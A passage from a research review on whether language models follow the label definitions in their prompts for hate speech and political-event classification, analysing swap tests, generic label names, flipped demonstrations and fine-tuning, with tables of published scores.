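Adding the law reduced the error in three cases and increased it in the other three. In all six, the model did much worse than a program that never reads the tweets. The experts considered about half or more of the tweets not prosecutable under each law, and the models rated many of these higher than the experts did. Since all 100 tweets were hateful in the ordinary sense, one would expect these higher ratings from a model that treats "prosecutable hate speech" as roughly the same as "hate speech". Some prompts with demonstrations beat the 0.76, so the models could learn the experts' threshold better from examples than from the law.

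Korre and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to use the law and rely on what they learned in pre-training. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish it, because they didn't count the answers that changed from one law to another. The annotators noted that the Italian law overlooks gender, so a direct test would be to check whether the models label fewer tweets about women as hate speech with that law in the prompt than without it.

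The reference labels are also unreliable. Agreement between pairs of experts, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), averaged 0.43 for the British law, 0.42 for the Italian and 0.19 for the Greek. The experts needed about three hours to study the laws and also consulted other legislation, but they still disagreed on tweets such as "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall", which one of them considered prosecutable given the politics of the time. If people with legal training can't agree on a label from the statute, a model's error is weak evidence of whether it followed the statute.

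#### Breaking a law into questions

German researchers Gnadt, Meidinger and Aßenmacher (2026), in *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026*, tried to make the legal definitions of insult and defamation easier to apply by turning them into yes-or-no questions. These offences are separate from hate speech but raise the same problem of deciding whether a post meets a legal threshold. The 3,263 tweets they used came with labels based on six questions, such as whether the post disparages someone and whether it states a fact or an opinion. About 13% of the tweets were criminally relevant.

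Four models received increasing amounts of legal detail. With only section numbers and titles, their average macro F1 was 0.534. A description of the offences raised it to 0.567. Putting all six questions in one prompt gave 0.559, and asking each in a separate prompt gave 0.592. In the last version, a fixed rule turned the six answers into the final label, so the model no longer had to combine them.

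The gains from legal detail were small compared with the 0.309 difference between the best and worst models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a much larger model than the other four, scored 0.440 when it was given just the section titles and no demonstrations. All four smaller models flagged too many tweets. Even the best configuration, which reached 0.733, was wrong about more than half of the tweets it flagged and missed 26% of the criminally relevant ones.

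Studies have reached conflicting results on incitement to hatred, the German offence closest to hate speech. Gnadt and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ludwig and colleagues, in which models did better when given abstract legal information than when given concrete detail, and barely matched laypeople who followed an annotation scheme. They also cite von Cossel (2026), who got better results by splitting the offence into subtasks and combining the answers with formal logic.

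Separate questions make it easier to see where a model departs from the law, because each answer can be checked against a human one. But they don't remove the model's default notion. A model that classifies almost any rude remark as "disparaging" will answer yes to that question too often, and the fixed rule will carry the error into the final label.

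## Exchanging the definitions between the labels

In most of the experiments so far, the definition and the label name applied to roughly the same posts. Researchers can separate their effects by keeping every definition as written and attaching it to a different label name. On nearly every post, the definition then requires one output while the name suggests another, so researchers don't have to search for the few posts where a definition and the model's default notion disagree.

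The HateXplain dataset suits this test because it has three labels, "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* defines hate speech as language that expresses hatred because of attributes such as race or religion, offensive language as abusive or insulting language that falls short of hate speech, and normal posts as neither. By these definitions, the post about the bus timetable is normal, the insult to the gamer is offensive and the post about Catholics is hate speech. If a researcher exchanges the definitions of "hate speech" and "normal", a model that follows the definitions must label the post about Catholics "normal" and the one about the timetable "hate speech", while a model that relies on the label names will label both as before.

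Three definitions can be paired with three labels in six ways, only one of which is correct. In the table, H, O and N stand for the definitions of hate speech, offensive and normal. The last column assumes equal numbers of each kind of post and a model that follows the definitions perfectly.

| Definition under "hate speech" | Under "offensive" | Under "normal" | Required label for the post about Catholics | Labels that match the original ones |
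|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | O | N | hate speech | all |
| O | H | N | offensive | a third |
| N | O | H | normal | a third |
| H | N | O | hate speech | a third |
| O | N | H | normal | none |
| N | H | O | offensive | none |

In the fourth row, "hate speech" keeps its own definition, so the post about Catholics can't show whether the model is using the definition in the prompt or its own notion. For each post, one of the five wrong pairings has this problem.

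### Four models with swapped and faulty definitions

Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues tested all the pairings in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, using GPT-4, Llama 3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral 7B. These models date from 2023 and 2024, and all but GPT-4 are small. Besides HateXplain, they used a dataset of mental health posts, a fact-checking dataset and e-SNLI, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4 labeled a sample with 500 posts for each label, and the other models labeled the complete test sets.

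For each model they compared the MCC under the correct pairing with the average over all the wrong ones. If *p* is the number of labels, there are *p*! pairings (3 × 2 × 1 = 6 for three labels), so

average MCC with swapped definitions = (sum of the MCCs for the wrong pairings) / (*p*! − 1)

In a second experiment, they kept the label names but rewrote the definitions to be slightly or completely wrong. In a third, they compared correct definitions with no definitions. The correct definitions therefore appear in all three experiments, and the table lists their score from each, for HateXplain only.

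| Model | No definition | Correct definitions | Slightly wrong | Completely wrong | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | **0.42**, 0.44, 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.14 | **0.21**, 0.15, 0.23 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.13 | **0.20**, 0.14, 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.01 | **0.05**, 0.09, 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The scores in bold come from the same experiment as the swapped ones. Relative to them, swapping the definitions lowered GPT-4's score by 0.15, Phi-3's by 0.14 and Llama 3's by only 0.04, and did not change Mistral's. Mistral's result is uninformative because its score was close to chance even with the correct definitions, so it had almost no room to fall.

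The three scores for correct definitions should be nearly equal, but the highest and lowest are 0.06 to 0.08 apart for each model. The spread is wider on e-SNLI, where Mistral scored 0.51, 0.40 and 0.32. Mohammadi and colleagues don't explain the differences. Llama 3's loss of 0.04 is smaller than these gaps, and its score with swapped definitions was slightly higher than its score with no definitions.

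### Which of the two conclusions is right

The paper draws two conclusions that are hard to reconcile. The abstract says that models "often default to their internal representations", especially on general tasks such as e-SNLI. But in discussing the swapped definitions, Mohammadi and colleagues write that models "generally prioritize the explicit definitions" when these conflict with what the models learned in training. The published scores can help decide between the two conclusions, but only once it is clear which labels count as correct when each label is paired with the wrong definition.

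Mohammadi and colleagues appear to have compared the models' outputs with the original labels. In one example from their paper, the first sentence describes a doctor and her assistant looking through medical manuals, and the second states that a doctor is studying. The original label is "neutral", because the second sentence may or may not be true. When the researchers exchanged the definitions of "neutral" and "entailment", Llama 3 answered "entailment", as the definitions in the prompt required, but they call this a misclassification. They also treat a falling score as a sign that models rely on the definitions, which makes sense only if the score measures agreement with the original labels.

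Under this scoring, a model that ignored the definitions would keep its score, and one that always followed them would fall below zero. How far below follows from the table of pairings. With three equally common labels, which the model also uses equally often, the MCC depends only on the accuracy *A*:

MCC = (*A* − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

A model that followed the definitions perfectly would match a third of the original labels under three of the five wrong pairings (an MCC of 0) and none under the other two (an MCC of −0.5), for an average of −0.2. If the model also makes ordinary mistakes, spread evenly over the other labels, every score shrinks in the same proportion. A model with an MCC of *M* under the correct pairing should therefore average −0.2*M* under the wrong ones.

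For GPT-4 that would be about −0.08, and its actual average was 0.27, so it certainly did not follow the definitions all the time. Suppose it followed them on a share *s* of the posts and went by the names on the rest. Then

0.27 = 0.42 × (1 − *s*) − 0.2 × 0.42 × *s* = 0.42 × (1 − 1.2*s*)

which gives *s* ≈ 0.30. GPT-4's drop is what one would expect if it had followed the definition on about 30% of the HateXplain posts. This is a rough calculation from published averages, and Mohammadi and colleagues report no such share.

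The estimate depends heavily on the starting score. The share is 21% if GPT-4's score with correct definitions is taken as 0.36, and 32% if it is taken as 0.44. One could also reasonably start from the score with no definitions, since a model that goes by the label names alone gets no help from definitions. GPT-4 scored 0.33 without them, which gives a share of about 15%.

The calculation also assumes that GPT-4 either followed the definition or went by the name. A prompt that made little sense might instead have confused it. If it had answered at random on 36% of the posts and gone by the names on the rest, its average would also have been 0.27, even though it never followed the definition. The falling score shows that swapping the definitions changed the model's answers, but not that the model applied the swapped definitions. Counting how often its answers matched the attached definition,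 and how often they matched the name, would have settled this.

Even so, the calculation supports the abstract's claim. If GPT-4 had followed the definitions on more than half of the posts, its average would have been below about 0.17. On e-SNLI its score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74, which corresponds to following the definitions about 9% of the time. The figure for Llama 3 on HateXplain is 16%. Phi-3 is the exception at 58%, but the formula fits it less well because its score was low to begin with and its test set had unequal numbers of the three labels. Completely wrong definitions lowered Phi-3's score only from 0.14 to 0.11, which would be unlikely if it followed definitions most of the time.

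The factor depends on the number of labels. For *p* labels it is −1/(*p*! − 1), which is −1 for two labels and about −0.04 for four. With two labels there is only one wrong pairing, so a model that follows the definitions gives the opposite answer on every post. Its score then changes sign, which confusion alone would not produce. With many labels, this average is nearly the same for a model that follows the definitions and one that guesses at random.

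#### When GPT-4 declined to answer

On e-SNLI, GPT-4 refused to label the sentences when the definitions were completely wrong. None of the other three models refused. Mohammadi and colleagues recorded the refusal as a "meta-response", meaning that the model declined because the definitions conflicted. They suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback made GPT-4 cautious, but they did not test this.

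The wrong definitions suggest a simpler reason. In them, "entailment" meant two opposite sentences that cannot both be true, "neutral" meant sentences that are always contradictory, and "contradiction" meant that the second sentence must be true if the first is. Two labels therefore covered contradictions and none covered sentences that neither follow from nor contradict each other, so no label was correct for the example with the doctor.

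GPT-4 answered when the definitions were swapped, which still leaves one correct label for every pair of sentences. It also answered on HateXplain when the definitions were completely wrong, scoring 0.31, almost as high as with no definitions. A refusal would have been far more useful to someone labeling posts, because it would have exposed a mistake in the prompt that a score close to the usual one hides.

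#### Definitions that contain their own label names

Definitions often repeat the name they belong to, which makes them harder to move to another name. In HateXplain, the definition of "normal" begins "Posts labeled as normal are those that do not contain any hate speech", and the definition of "offensive" begins by explaining how people use that term. If the definition of "normal" were placed under "hate speech" without editing, it would still describe its posts as labeled "normal", so a model that answered "normal" would have some support in the prompt.

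If the researchers swapped the definitions without removing the label names in them, some answers counted as ignoring the definitions may have followed their wording literally. A cleaner test would first remove every label name from each definition, including the names of the other categories. This takes care with hate speech, because many definitions explain offensive language by contrasting it with hateful language.

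### Generic names and swapped names

Political scientists have developed a fuller set of such tests, because they often need a model to apply a codebook whose categories have everyday names. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith propose a five-stage process in which researchers put the codebook into a regular format, check whether a model can handle it at all, measure accuracy on labeled texts, study the errors and, if the results are still poor, train the model further. The paper includes seven tests, several of which need no reference labels.

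Their main example is BFRS, a codebook for sorting short reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 event types, such as riot, assassination and terrorism. Each entry has a label name, a one-sentence definition, notes on what the category includes and excludes, and an example of each.

In one of the simplest tests, the model is given a definition copied word for word from the codebook and has to name the label it belongs to. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model all did well. Halterman and Keith dropped a fourth model, OLMo 7B, after it performed very poorly in these early checks. The remaining models could find a definition in a long prompt and connect it to its label, so if they fail to apply it to a news report in the harder tests, the reason is probably not that they mixed up the definitions.

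In the generic-name test, the researcher replaces every label name with a code such as LABEL_1 and keeps the definitions. In the swapped-name test, each definition gets the name of another category, as in the HateXplain experiment. Here the correct answer is the name now attached to the definition that matches the text, so a higher score means the model follows the definitions more.

With the normal codebook, Llama's weighted F1 was 0.57 and Mistral's was 0.53. (Weighted F1 averages the F1 of all the labels, counting common labels more.) Both models did worse with generic label names and with swapped ones, but Halterman and Keith show these results only in a bar chart, without exact figures. They conclude that the models rely on the meaning of the names.

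Two other findings support their conclusion. Mistral's score fell to 0.20 when they cut its codebook to the names and one-sentence definitions, but rose to 0.29 when they removed the definitions too. The prompts in this comparison also lacked the final reminder to output only a label, so part of the difference may come from answers in the wrong format. Reading the model's answers, they also found that Mistral labeled one event in a dataset of American protests "rally" when the word appeared in the first sentence of the report, though the event clearly fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration.

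A lower score with generic names can also have another cause, however. Matching LABEL_7 to riots and LABEL_9 to terrorism is an extra step that a model can skip when the label is simply "riot". Some of the loss may come from this step, and that part would reveal little about whether the model uses the definitions. The problem should be smaller with the two or three labels that are usual in hate speech research.

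Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, apply a version of the generic-name test to each category separately, using Llama 3.3 70B and the same codebook on violence in Pakistan. They take the model's F1 on a category with its real name and subtract its F1 with an anonymous code, such as L001. The difference is positive when the name improves the model's performance and negative when it hurts it. They use this difference only to flag names for review, since it doesn't prove that a name is badly chosen.

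The same subtraction would also help with a hate speech prompt. Suppose the definition is narrow and the label is named "toxic". If F1 rises when the user replaces "toxic" with "A", the name was probably leading the model to apply the label to insults that the definition excludes. The user could then change the name, which is much easier than changing the model.

### A richer codebook and a reversed one

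*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) repeats these tests on a task in which small differences in wording decide the label. A model reads a news report and classifies what one actor does to another into one of 15 categories. When an activist announces a hunger strike, the correct label is "threaten"; carrying it out is "protest", and ending it after negotiations is "yield". A model that merely associates hunger strikes with protest will get two of the three wrong.

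He and colleagues compared three prompts on 1,033 reports, using four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With only the label names, the average macro F1 was 0.457. Short definitions raised it to 0.574, and a richer codebook, with examples and rules for easily confused cases, raised it to 0.633. When they merged the 15 categories into cooperation and conflict, the gain almost vanished, with the names alone giving 0.893 and the richer codebook 0.914.

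The richer codebook worked very well on the 15 categories by the usual standard, but when He and colleagues reversed the order of its entries on 312 of the reports, keeping every name and definition the same, 21.2% of the labels changed. Accuracy was 0.619 in the original order and 0.625 in the reversed one, so an average model went from about 193 correct labels to 195 while changing about 66. With the short definitions, 25.5% of the labels changed. Halterman and Keith had also found that all four of their models were sensitive to the order of the entries.

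The order of the categories in the prompt evidently affects the label on many reports, perhaps those that are hard for the model to classify. These changes cannot come from a conflict between the definition and the default notion, because both stayed the same, or from random sampling, because the models always output the most likely continuation.

This affects how to interpret the change rates in hate speech research. In a separate test with only two categories, cooperation and conflict, reversing the order of the definitions in the richer codebook still changed 13.6% of the labels. In the experiments by Casanova and colleagues, adding the right definition of hate speech changed 11.3%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the tasks and most of the models differ. But a researcher who finds that a definition changes one label in nine should also measure how many labels change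 when the same definitions are reordered.

#### Names against definitions

He and colleagues then ran the generic-name and swapped-name tests on the same 312 reports. The last two columns give the weighted F1, scored against the definitions in the prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy with the normal codebook | F1 with generic names | F1 with swapped names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short definitions | 0.612 | 0.566 | 0.105 |
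| Richer codebook | 0.619 | 0.519 | 0.081 |
| Richer codebook, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.152 |
| One labeled example per category, no definitions | 0.454 | 0.152 | 0.064 |

With generic label names, the models did far better when the prompt contained definitions than when it contained only examples, so they can make substantial use of a definition when the name is uninformative. When the names did not match their definitions, the scores fell sharply. In one case, the label "aid" was given the definition of a threat. A model then read that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree and answered "threaten" instead of "aid".

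Even the score of 0.081 does not prove that the models sometimes followed the definitions. A model that ignored them would still make mistakes, and a few of these would happen to match the required label. Asking the models to reason step by step nearly doubled the score for the richer codebook, to 0.152, which is still very low.

The richer codebook gave the best accuracy in the main experiment but scored lower than the short definitions in both tests with changed names. So the codebook changes that improved accuracy did not make the models more likely to use a new name for a category.

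The swapped-name test has a serious flaw, which He and colleagues point out themselves. They changed the name at the head of each entry but left the original names elsewhere in the prompt. In the general instructions, convicting and arresting someone still counted as "coerce", and halted cooperation still counted as "sanction". The sample outputs at the end also kept their original names. A model that labeled an arrest "coerce" therefore contradicted the renamed entry but followed the general instructions.

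The richer codebook contains more of these leftover rules than the short one, which might explain its lower score. He and colleagues accept that the test cannot separate the effect of familiar names from the effect of contradictory instructions. The generic-name test has the same problem in a milder form, because they replaced the names in the sample outputs but not in the rules.

Halterman and Keith's results may have the same weakness. Their published prompt for the reports from Pakistan repeats the category names in headings, notes and examples, such as an explanation that a killing "is an ASSASSINATION because" the attacker chose the victim deliberately. They don't say whether they changed these names when they swapped the labels. If they did not, a low score would partly reflect contradictions within the prompt.

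### Renaming a category and moving its boundary

A model may be right to distrust a prompt whose definitions have been swapped. Someone hired to label posts who read that "hate speech" means a post with nothing hateful in it would assume that two definitions had been switched by mistake, and would either ask or quietly correct them. The prompt that Mohammadi and colleagues print does not tell the model that the swap is deliberate. A model that corrects the swap is counted as failing to follow the definition, although the user of an ordinary prompt would often want that correction. Nobody knows how well people would have done with the altered codebooks, because He and colleagues didn't give them to human coders.

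The test could be made fairer by adding a sentence to the prompt saying that the label names are arbitrary codes and only the definitions count. If the model still answered by the names, it would be much less plausible that it was correcting a mistake. Safety training might still affect the results for hate speech, since a model may resist labeling an attack on Catholics "normal" under any instructions.

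A more basic difficulty is that users rarely want to exchange two categories. They want to decide whether attacks on an occupation count as hate speech, or whether an insult counts when it has nothing to do with identity. Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately left such questions out by excluding definitions on which experts can reasonably differ and using only clear contrasts between right and wrong. Otherwise they could not have told whether a score changed because of sensitivity to the definition or because of disagreement about the concept, which is normal with hate speech.

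A model can pass a swap test without using the details of any definition. Suppose the definitions of "hate speech" and "normal" have changed places, and the model recognizes the text under "normal" as a description of hate speech. It can then keep its default notion of hate speech and write "normal" wherever it would have written "hate speech". The posts about Catholics and the timetable both get the required labels. But if the model's default notion includes attacks on estate agents, it will label that post "normal" too, even if the definition excludes occupations.

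A model could also fail every swap and still apply a narrow definition correctly under its usual name, because the name would not contradict the definition. He and colleagues accordingly write that their tests do not imitate realistic revisions of a codebook. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, note the same limit in their own audit of reassigned definitions, which tests whether a model adopts a new pairing of names and definitions, "not new category boundaries". To test whether a model adopts a new boundary, the researcher has to keep the names in place and change a rule, as Halterman and Keith do in another of their tests by adding an exclusion to the codebook.

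## Setting definitions against labelled examples

Many prompts contain both a definition and labelled examples, and the two can imply different labels for the same post. Suppose a platform narrows its definition of hate speech to attacks on race, religion and similar characteristics, but its prompt still includes an old example that labels "You are hopeless at this game" as hateful. The model then has to label "Worst goalkeeper in the league, just quit", which is not hateful under the new definition but resembles the example labelled hateful.

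When the definition and the labelled examples agree, accuracy can't show which one a model uses. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two as separate ways to moderate posts on the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 random posts, Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 with the full written policy and 0.59 with past moderation decisions as examples. Annotators judged only 2.7% of these posts to break the policy, so both scores depend on about 27 posts, too few to rule out a real difference.

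### Moving every definition to another label

Mishra and colleagues first tested definitions against label names, with no labelled examples in the prompt. They used news reports of American protests, reports of political violence in Pakistan and sentences from party manifestos. As in the earlier swap tests, they kept the text of each definition and gave it a different label. The earlier tests relied on a drop in the model's score, but Mishra and colleagues also recorded which label the model chose.

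Suppose a codebook has *J* categories, with label names ℓ₁ to ℓ_J and definitions *d*₁ to *d*_J. Normally *d*ⱼ belongs to ℓⱼ. The altered codebook attaches *d*ⱼ to another label, ℓ_π(j), where π is a rearrangement that leaves no definition in its old place, so π(*j*) ≠ *j* for every *j*. If human annotators put a text in category *j*, the model's output falls into one of four classes:

- Definition: the output is ℓ_π(j), the label that the altered codebook requires.
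- Original: the output is ℓⱼ, the label that the annotators gave.
- Other: the output is any other valid label.
- Invalid: the output contains no valid label.

For example, the prompt might give the label "terrorism" the definition of a riot. For a report of a riot, the answer "terrorism" then counts as Definition, "riot" as Original and "assassination" as Other.

The Mistral-7B figures are averages over ten rearrangements, each tested on 1,000 texts. The Llama 3.3 70B figures come from one rearrangement, tested on 200 texts.

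| Texts (number of labels) | Model | Definition | Original | Other | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests (8) | Mistral-7B | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 57.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Political violence (12) | Mistral-7B | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% |
| | Llama 3.3 70B | 24.5% | 45.0% | 30.5% | 0% |
| Party manifestos (49) | Mistral-7B | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% |
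| | Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 49.5% | 50.5% | 0% |

Both models gave the original label more often than the one the definitions required, on all three kinds of text. So did Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B, which Mishra and colleagues tested on the smaller sample.

As in the tests by He and colleagues, some of the answers counted as Definition will be mistakes that matched the required label by luck. A random rearrangement is equally likely to pick any of the *J* − 1 other labels, so the share of such lucky matches should be about

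(Definition + Other) / (*J* − 1)

For Mistral, the luck level is about 6% on protests, 7% on violence and 1% on manifestos. Its shares are only 2 to 6 points higher, so the definitions seem to have determined very few of its labels. Llama 70B is well above the luck level on protests and violence, where it probably followed the definitions on a minority of texts. But a single rearrangement gives only a rough estimate. For example, Mistral's share on violence was 6.0% in the smaller sample, less than half its average over ten rearrangements.

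The manifesto results partly reflect a very hard task. In *Right Domain, Wrong Code* (Li and Fang, 2026), four of the stronger commercial models found the exact code for only 30.9% to 48.4% of manifesto sentences with the unaltered 56-code scheme. A model that tried to follow rearranged definitions would therefore still mislabel more than half of the sentences. But the difficulty doesn't explain why Llama 70B gave 49.5% of them the original label and none the label required by the rearranged definitions. Its weighted F1 with the normal codebook was about the same, 0.495, so it labeled the sentences roughly as if the definitions hadn't changed.

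Mishra and colleagues kept each entry's notes and examples unchanged, so leftover label names may also have lowered adherence, as in the earlier swap tests.

### Fine-tuning on the original labels

Fine-tuning usually makes a model more accurate at a task, and it might also make the model better at using the codebook. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each of the three datasets, using between 4,710 and 20,978 texts with their original human labels. They then repeated the test with the same texts and the same ten rearrangements. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

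| Texts | Mistral-7B: Definition | Mistral-7B: Original | Llama 3.1 8B: Definition | Llama 3.1 8B: Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protests | −3.92 | +10.81 | −2.97 | +9.93 |
| Political violence | −0.18 | +29.44 | +1.15 | +18.96 |
| Party manifestos | −0.12 | +7.78 | +1.96 | +4.63 |

Agreement with the original labels rose in all six cases. Adherence to the definitions rose reliably in only one, Llama on manifestos (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 3.19 points). Adherence fell for both models on protests, and the other three changes could be due to chance. With the normal codebook, all six fine-tuned models scored higher than before fine-tuning, so a user who checked only accuracy would have seen only improvement.

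On political violence, Mistral's agreement with the original labels rose from about 21% to 50%, while its adherence stayed near 13%. Nearly all the gain therefore came from texts to which it had previously given a third label or no valid label. It had learned to classify texts into the annotators' categories without using the definitions. Every training label followed the original pairing, so the training did not reward using the definitions.

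Fine-tuning can also teach a model to use a label against its ordinary meaning. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested models on whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with "yes" and "no" swapped. Models given only demonstrations did very badly, while fine-tuned models did much better. Fine-tuning seems to teach whatever pairing of label and meaning the training data contains, so training on policies that contradict each other might make a model rely more on the one in the prompt.

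### What retrieved examples add

A program can choose demonstrations for each text by searching a set of labeled examples for the most similar ones. Mishra and colleagues did this with a sentence encoder, the kind of program used for the DSF score, and put the 8 nearest examples in the prompt for manifestos, 10 for protests and 20 for violence. They compared the results with a nearest-neighbor vote, which takes the most common label among the retrieved examples instead of having a language model choose the label.

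These are the weighted F1 scores for Mistral-7B, with all definitions and labels in their original places:

| Source of the label | Manifestos | Protests | Political violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with codebook only | 0.404 | 0.658 | 0.548 |
| Model with retrieved examples only | 0.555 | 0.710 | 0.778 |
| Model with codebook and retrieved examples | 0.551 | 0.677 | 0.774 |
| Nearest-neighbor vote | 0.515 | 0.649 | 0.760 |

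Adding retrieved examples to the codebook raised F1 on violence by 0.226, and the vote alone scored 0.212 higher than the codebook alone. The vote recovered 74% to 93% of the gain across the development and test sets for manifestos and violence. Mishra and colleagues left out protests because the gain there was too small to give a stable ratio.

The vote doesn't use a definition, so most of this improvement need not depend on one. Deleting the codebook from a prompt with retrieved examples did not reduce Mistral's performance on the test sets. Including the codebook lowered Llama 70B's F1 from 0.610 to 0.570 on manifestos and from 0.685 to 0.639 on protests. Bateni found something similar on HateCheck, where definitions no longer helped once the prompt contained eight demonstrations.

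However, the models did not simply count labels. On the reports of violence where support for the two leading labels was closest to equal, Mistral was right 58.4% of the time and the vote 49.3%. When all the retrieved examples for a manifesto sentence had the same label, Mistral was right 83.1% of the time, but copying that label would have been right 93.8% of the time.

When all the examples share a label, models without instruction tuning may copy it almost every time. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, gave six such models, with up to 8 billion parameters, short descriptions of dogs after eight demonstrations all labelled "cat". Accuracy was at most 12%, compared with 51% to 86% when the demonstrations had balanced labels. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels to zero with eight. One chat model copied much less when Liu used its normal conversation format, so the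 risk for ordinary chatbots is less clear. But hate speech datasets often have only two labels, so all the retrieved examples are likely to share one.

### Crossing definitions with demonstrations

Mishra and colleagues then changed the definitions and the demonstration labels independently. In the main version of this experiment, they exchanged only two categories in each dataset, such as assassination and terrorism in the violence reports. The retrieved texts and their order stayed the same. These are the weighted F1 scores on political violence:

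| Definitions | Demonstration labels | F1 measured against | Mistral-7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | original | original labels | 0.774 | 0.806 |
| original | exchanged | original labels | 0.455 | 0.430 |
| exchanged | no demonstrations | exchanged labels | 0.245 | 0.562 |
| exchanged | original | exchanged labels | 0.370 | 0.392 |
| exchanged | exchanged | exchanged labels | 0.739 | 0.793 |

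When the demonstrations contradicted the swapped definitions, Mistral's F1 for those definitions was 0.370. Relabelling the demonstrations to match the definitions raised it to 0.739. Llama's scores were similar.

Even Mistral's F1 of 0.370 overstates how far it followed the definitions, because the exchange affects only the assassination and terrorism reports, which make up about 51% of the violence reports. A model that always followed the demonstrations would still classify the rest as accurately as usual. If F1 behaves roughly like accuracy, Mistral would then score about 0.49 × 0.774 = 0.38, and Llama would score 0.39. Both predictions are close to the actual scores, so neither model seems to have followed the exchanged definitions much when the demonstrations contradicted them.

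The scores without demonstrations show that the two models reached this point differently. Llama scored 0.704 with the normal codebook and 0.562 with the exchanged one. It would have scored about 0.34 if it had ignored the exchange, so it apparently followed the new definitions on around 60% of the affected reports. Twenty demonstrations with the old labels reduced that share to almost nothing. Mistral's score of 0.245 is no higher than expected if it had ignored the new definitions from the start. Only Llama's result is good evidence that demonstrations can stop a model from applying a definition it would otherwise use.

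The high scores after relabeling the demonstrations do not prove that a model followed the definitions either, because it could have copied the demonstrations. Llama switched to the other label on 89% of the reports it had previously called assassination or terrorism when the prompt contained demonstrations with the two labels swapped, but no codebook or list of labels. Mishra and colleagues therefore describe these results as agreement with the new mapping, whatever its source.

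Adding the original codebook to the exchanged demonstrations reduced Llama's switching from 69% to 20% on protests and from 71% to 9% on manifestos, but only from 89% to 79% on violence. The violence prompts had the most demonstrations, and on average 76% of these shared one label, compared with 52.5% for manifestos, which may explain why the codebook had less effect on violence. The codebook also listed the available labels, so the definitions alone don't explain the whole drop in switching. When both prompts listed the labels, adding the codebook raised Llama's F1 on manifestos only from 0.538 to 0.543.

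Familiar label names also complicate the comparison, because when only the definitions change, the names and the demonstrations both support the old labels. Mishra and colleagues tested the effect of the names by replacing them with neutral identifiers. Mistral's F1 for the exchanged definitions then rose from 0.221 to 0.480 on protests, where the exchanged categories were "protest" and "rally", but only from 0.370 to 0.400 on violence. The names evidently mattered much more for protests than for violence.

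When every category received a new definition, Mistral's F1 on violence was 0.025 with the old demonstrations and 0.704 with ones that matched the new definitions. The gap is larger here partly because the old demonstrations no longer lead to a correct answer on any report.

A related experiment suggests that one sentence of ordinary usage can make a model stop following a stated definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to treat one word as if it meant another, such as "letter" for "mouse". The model then tended to complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and gray with "letter". After one sentence that used "mouse" in its normal sense, it again tended to use "mouse". Without the redefinition, the same sentence had almost no effect. The test covered 870 word pairs but only one model,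 and it involved completing sentences rather than classifying texts.

### Demonstrations with flipped labels

Researchers first tested conflicts between demonstrations and label names, and added definitions later. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) flipped the labels of demonstrations in several two-label tasks, including the hate speech dataset ETHOS, so a hateful comment in the prompt might have the label for harmless ones. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per label and no definition. They scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that learned the flipped pairing would score below 50%.

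When the labels in the demonstrations were flipped, smaller models mostly kept to the labels' usual meaning, while larger ones often followed the demonstrations. With every label flipped, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the tasks fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing all its original answers would have given 9.7%, so it had learned most of the flipped labelling. The accuracy of the largest version of Google's PaLM fell to 31%.

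Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, learned arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" from demonstrations better than PaLM did, but its accuracy never fell below chance when the labels in the demonstrations were flipped. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens a model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of labels more than its ability to learn from examples. This can't hold equally for every kind of instruction tuning, because text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned models, readily followed flipped labels.

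*Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) repeated the experiment on open models, including chat versions, and again found that flipped labels influenced larger models more. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and concluded that small models cannot flip their labels. The main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one. No answer can match both, so the rate would be zero for any model.

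The accuracies on ETHOS lead to a different conclusion. They are for eight demonstrations, scored against the true labels:

| Model | Correct demonstrations | Flipped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 75.2% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 66.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68.4% | 59.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.1% | 36.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 73.0% | 35.9% |
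| Gemma 3 4B | 69.1% | 57.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.1% | 43.1% |

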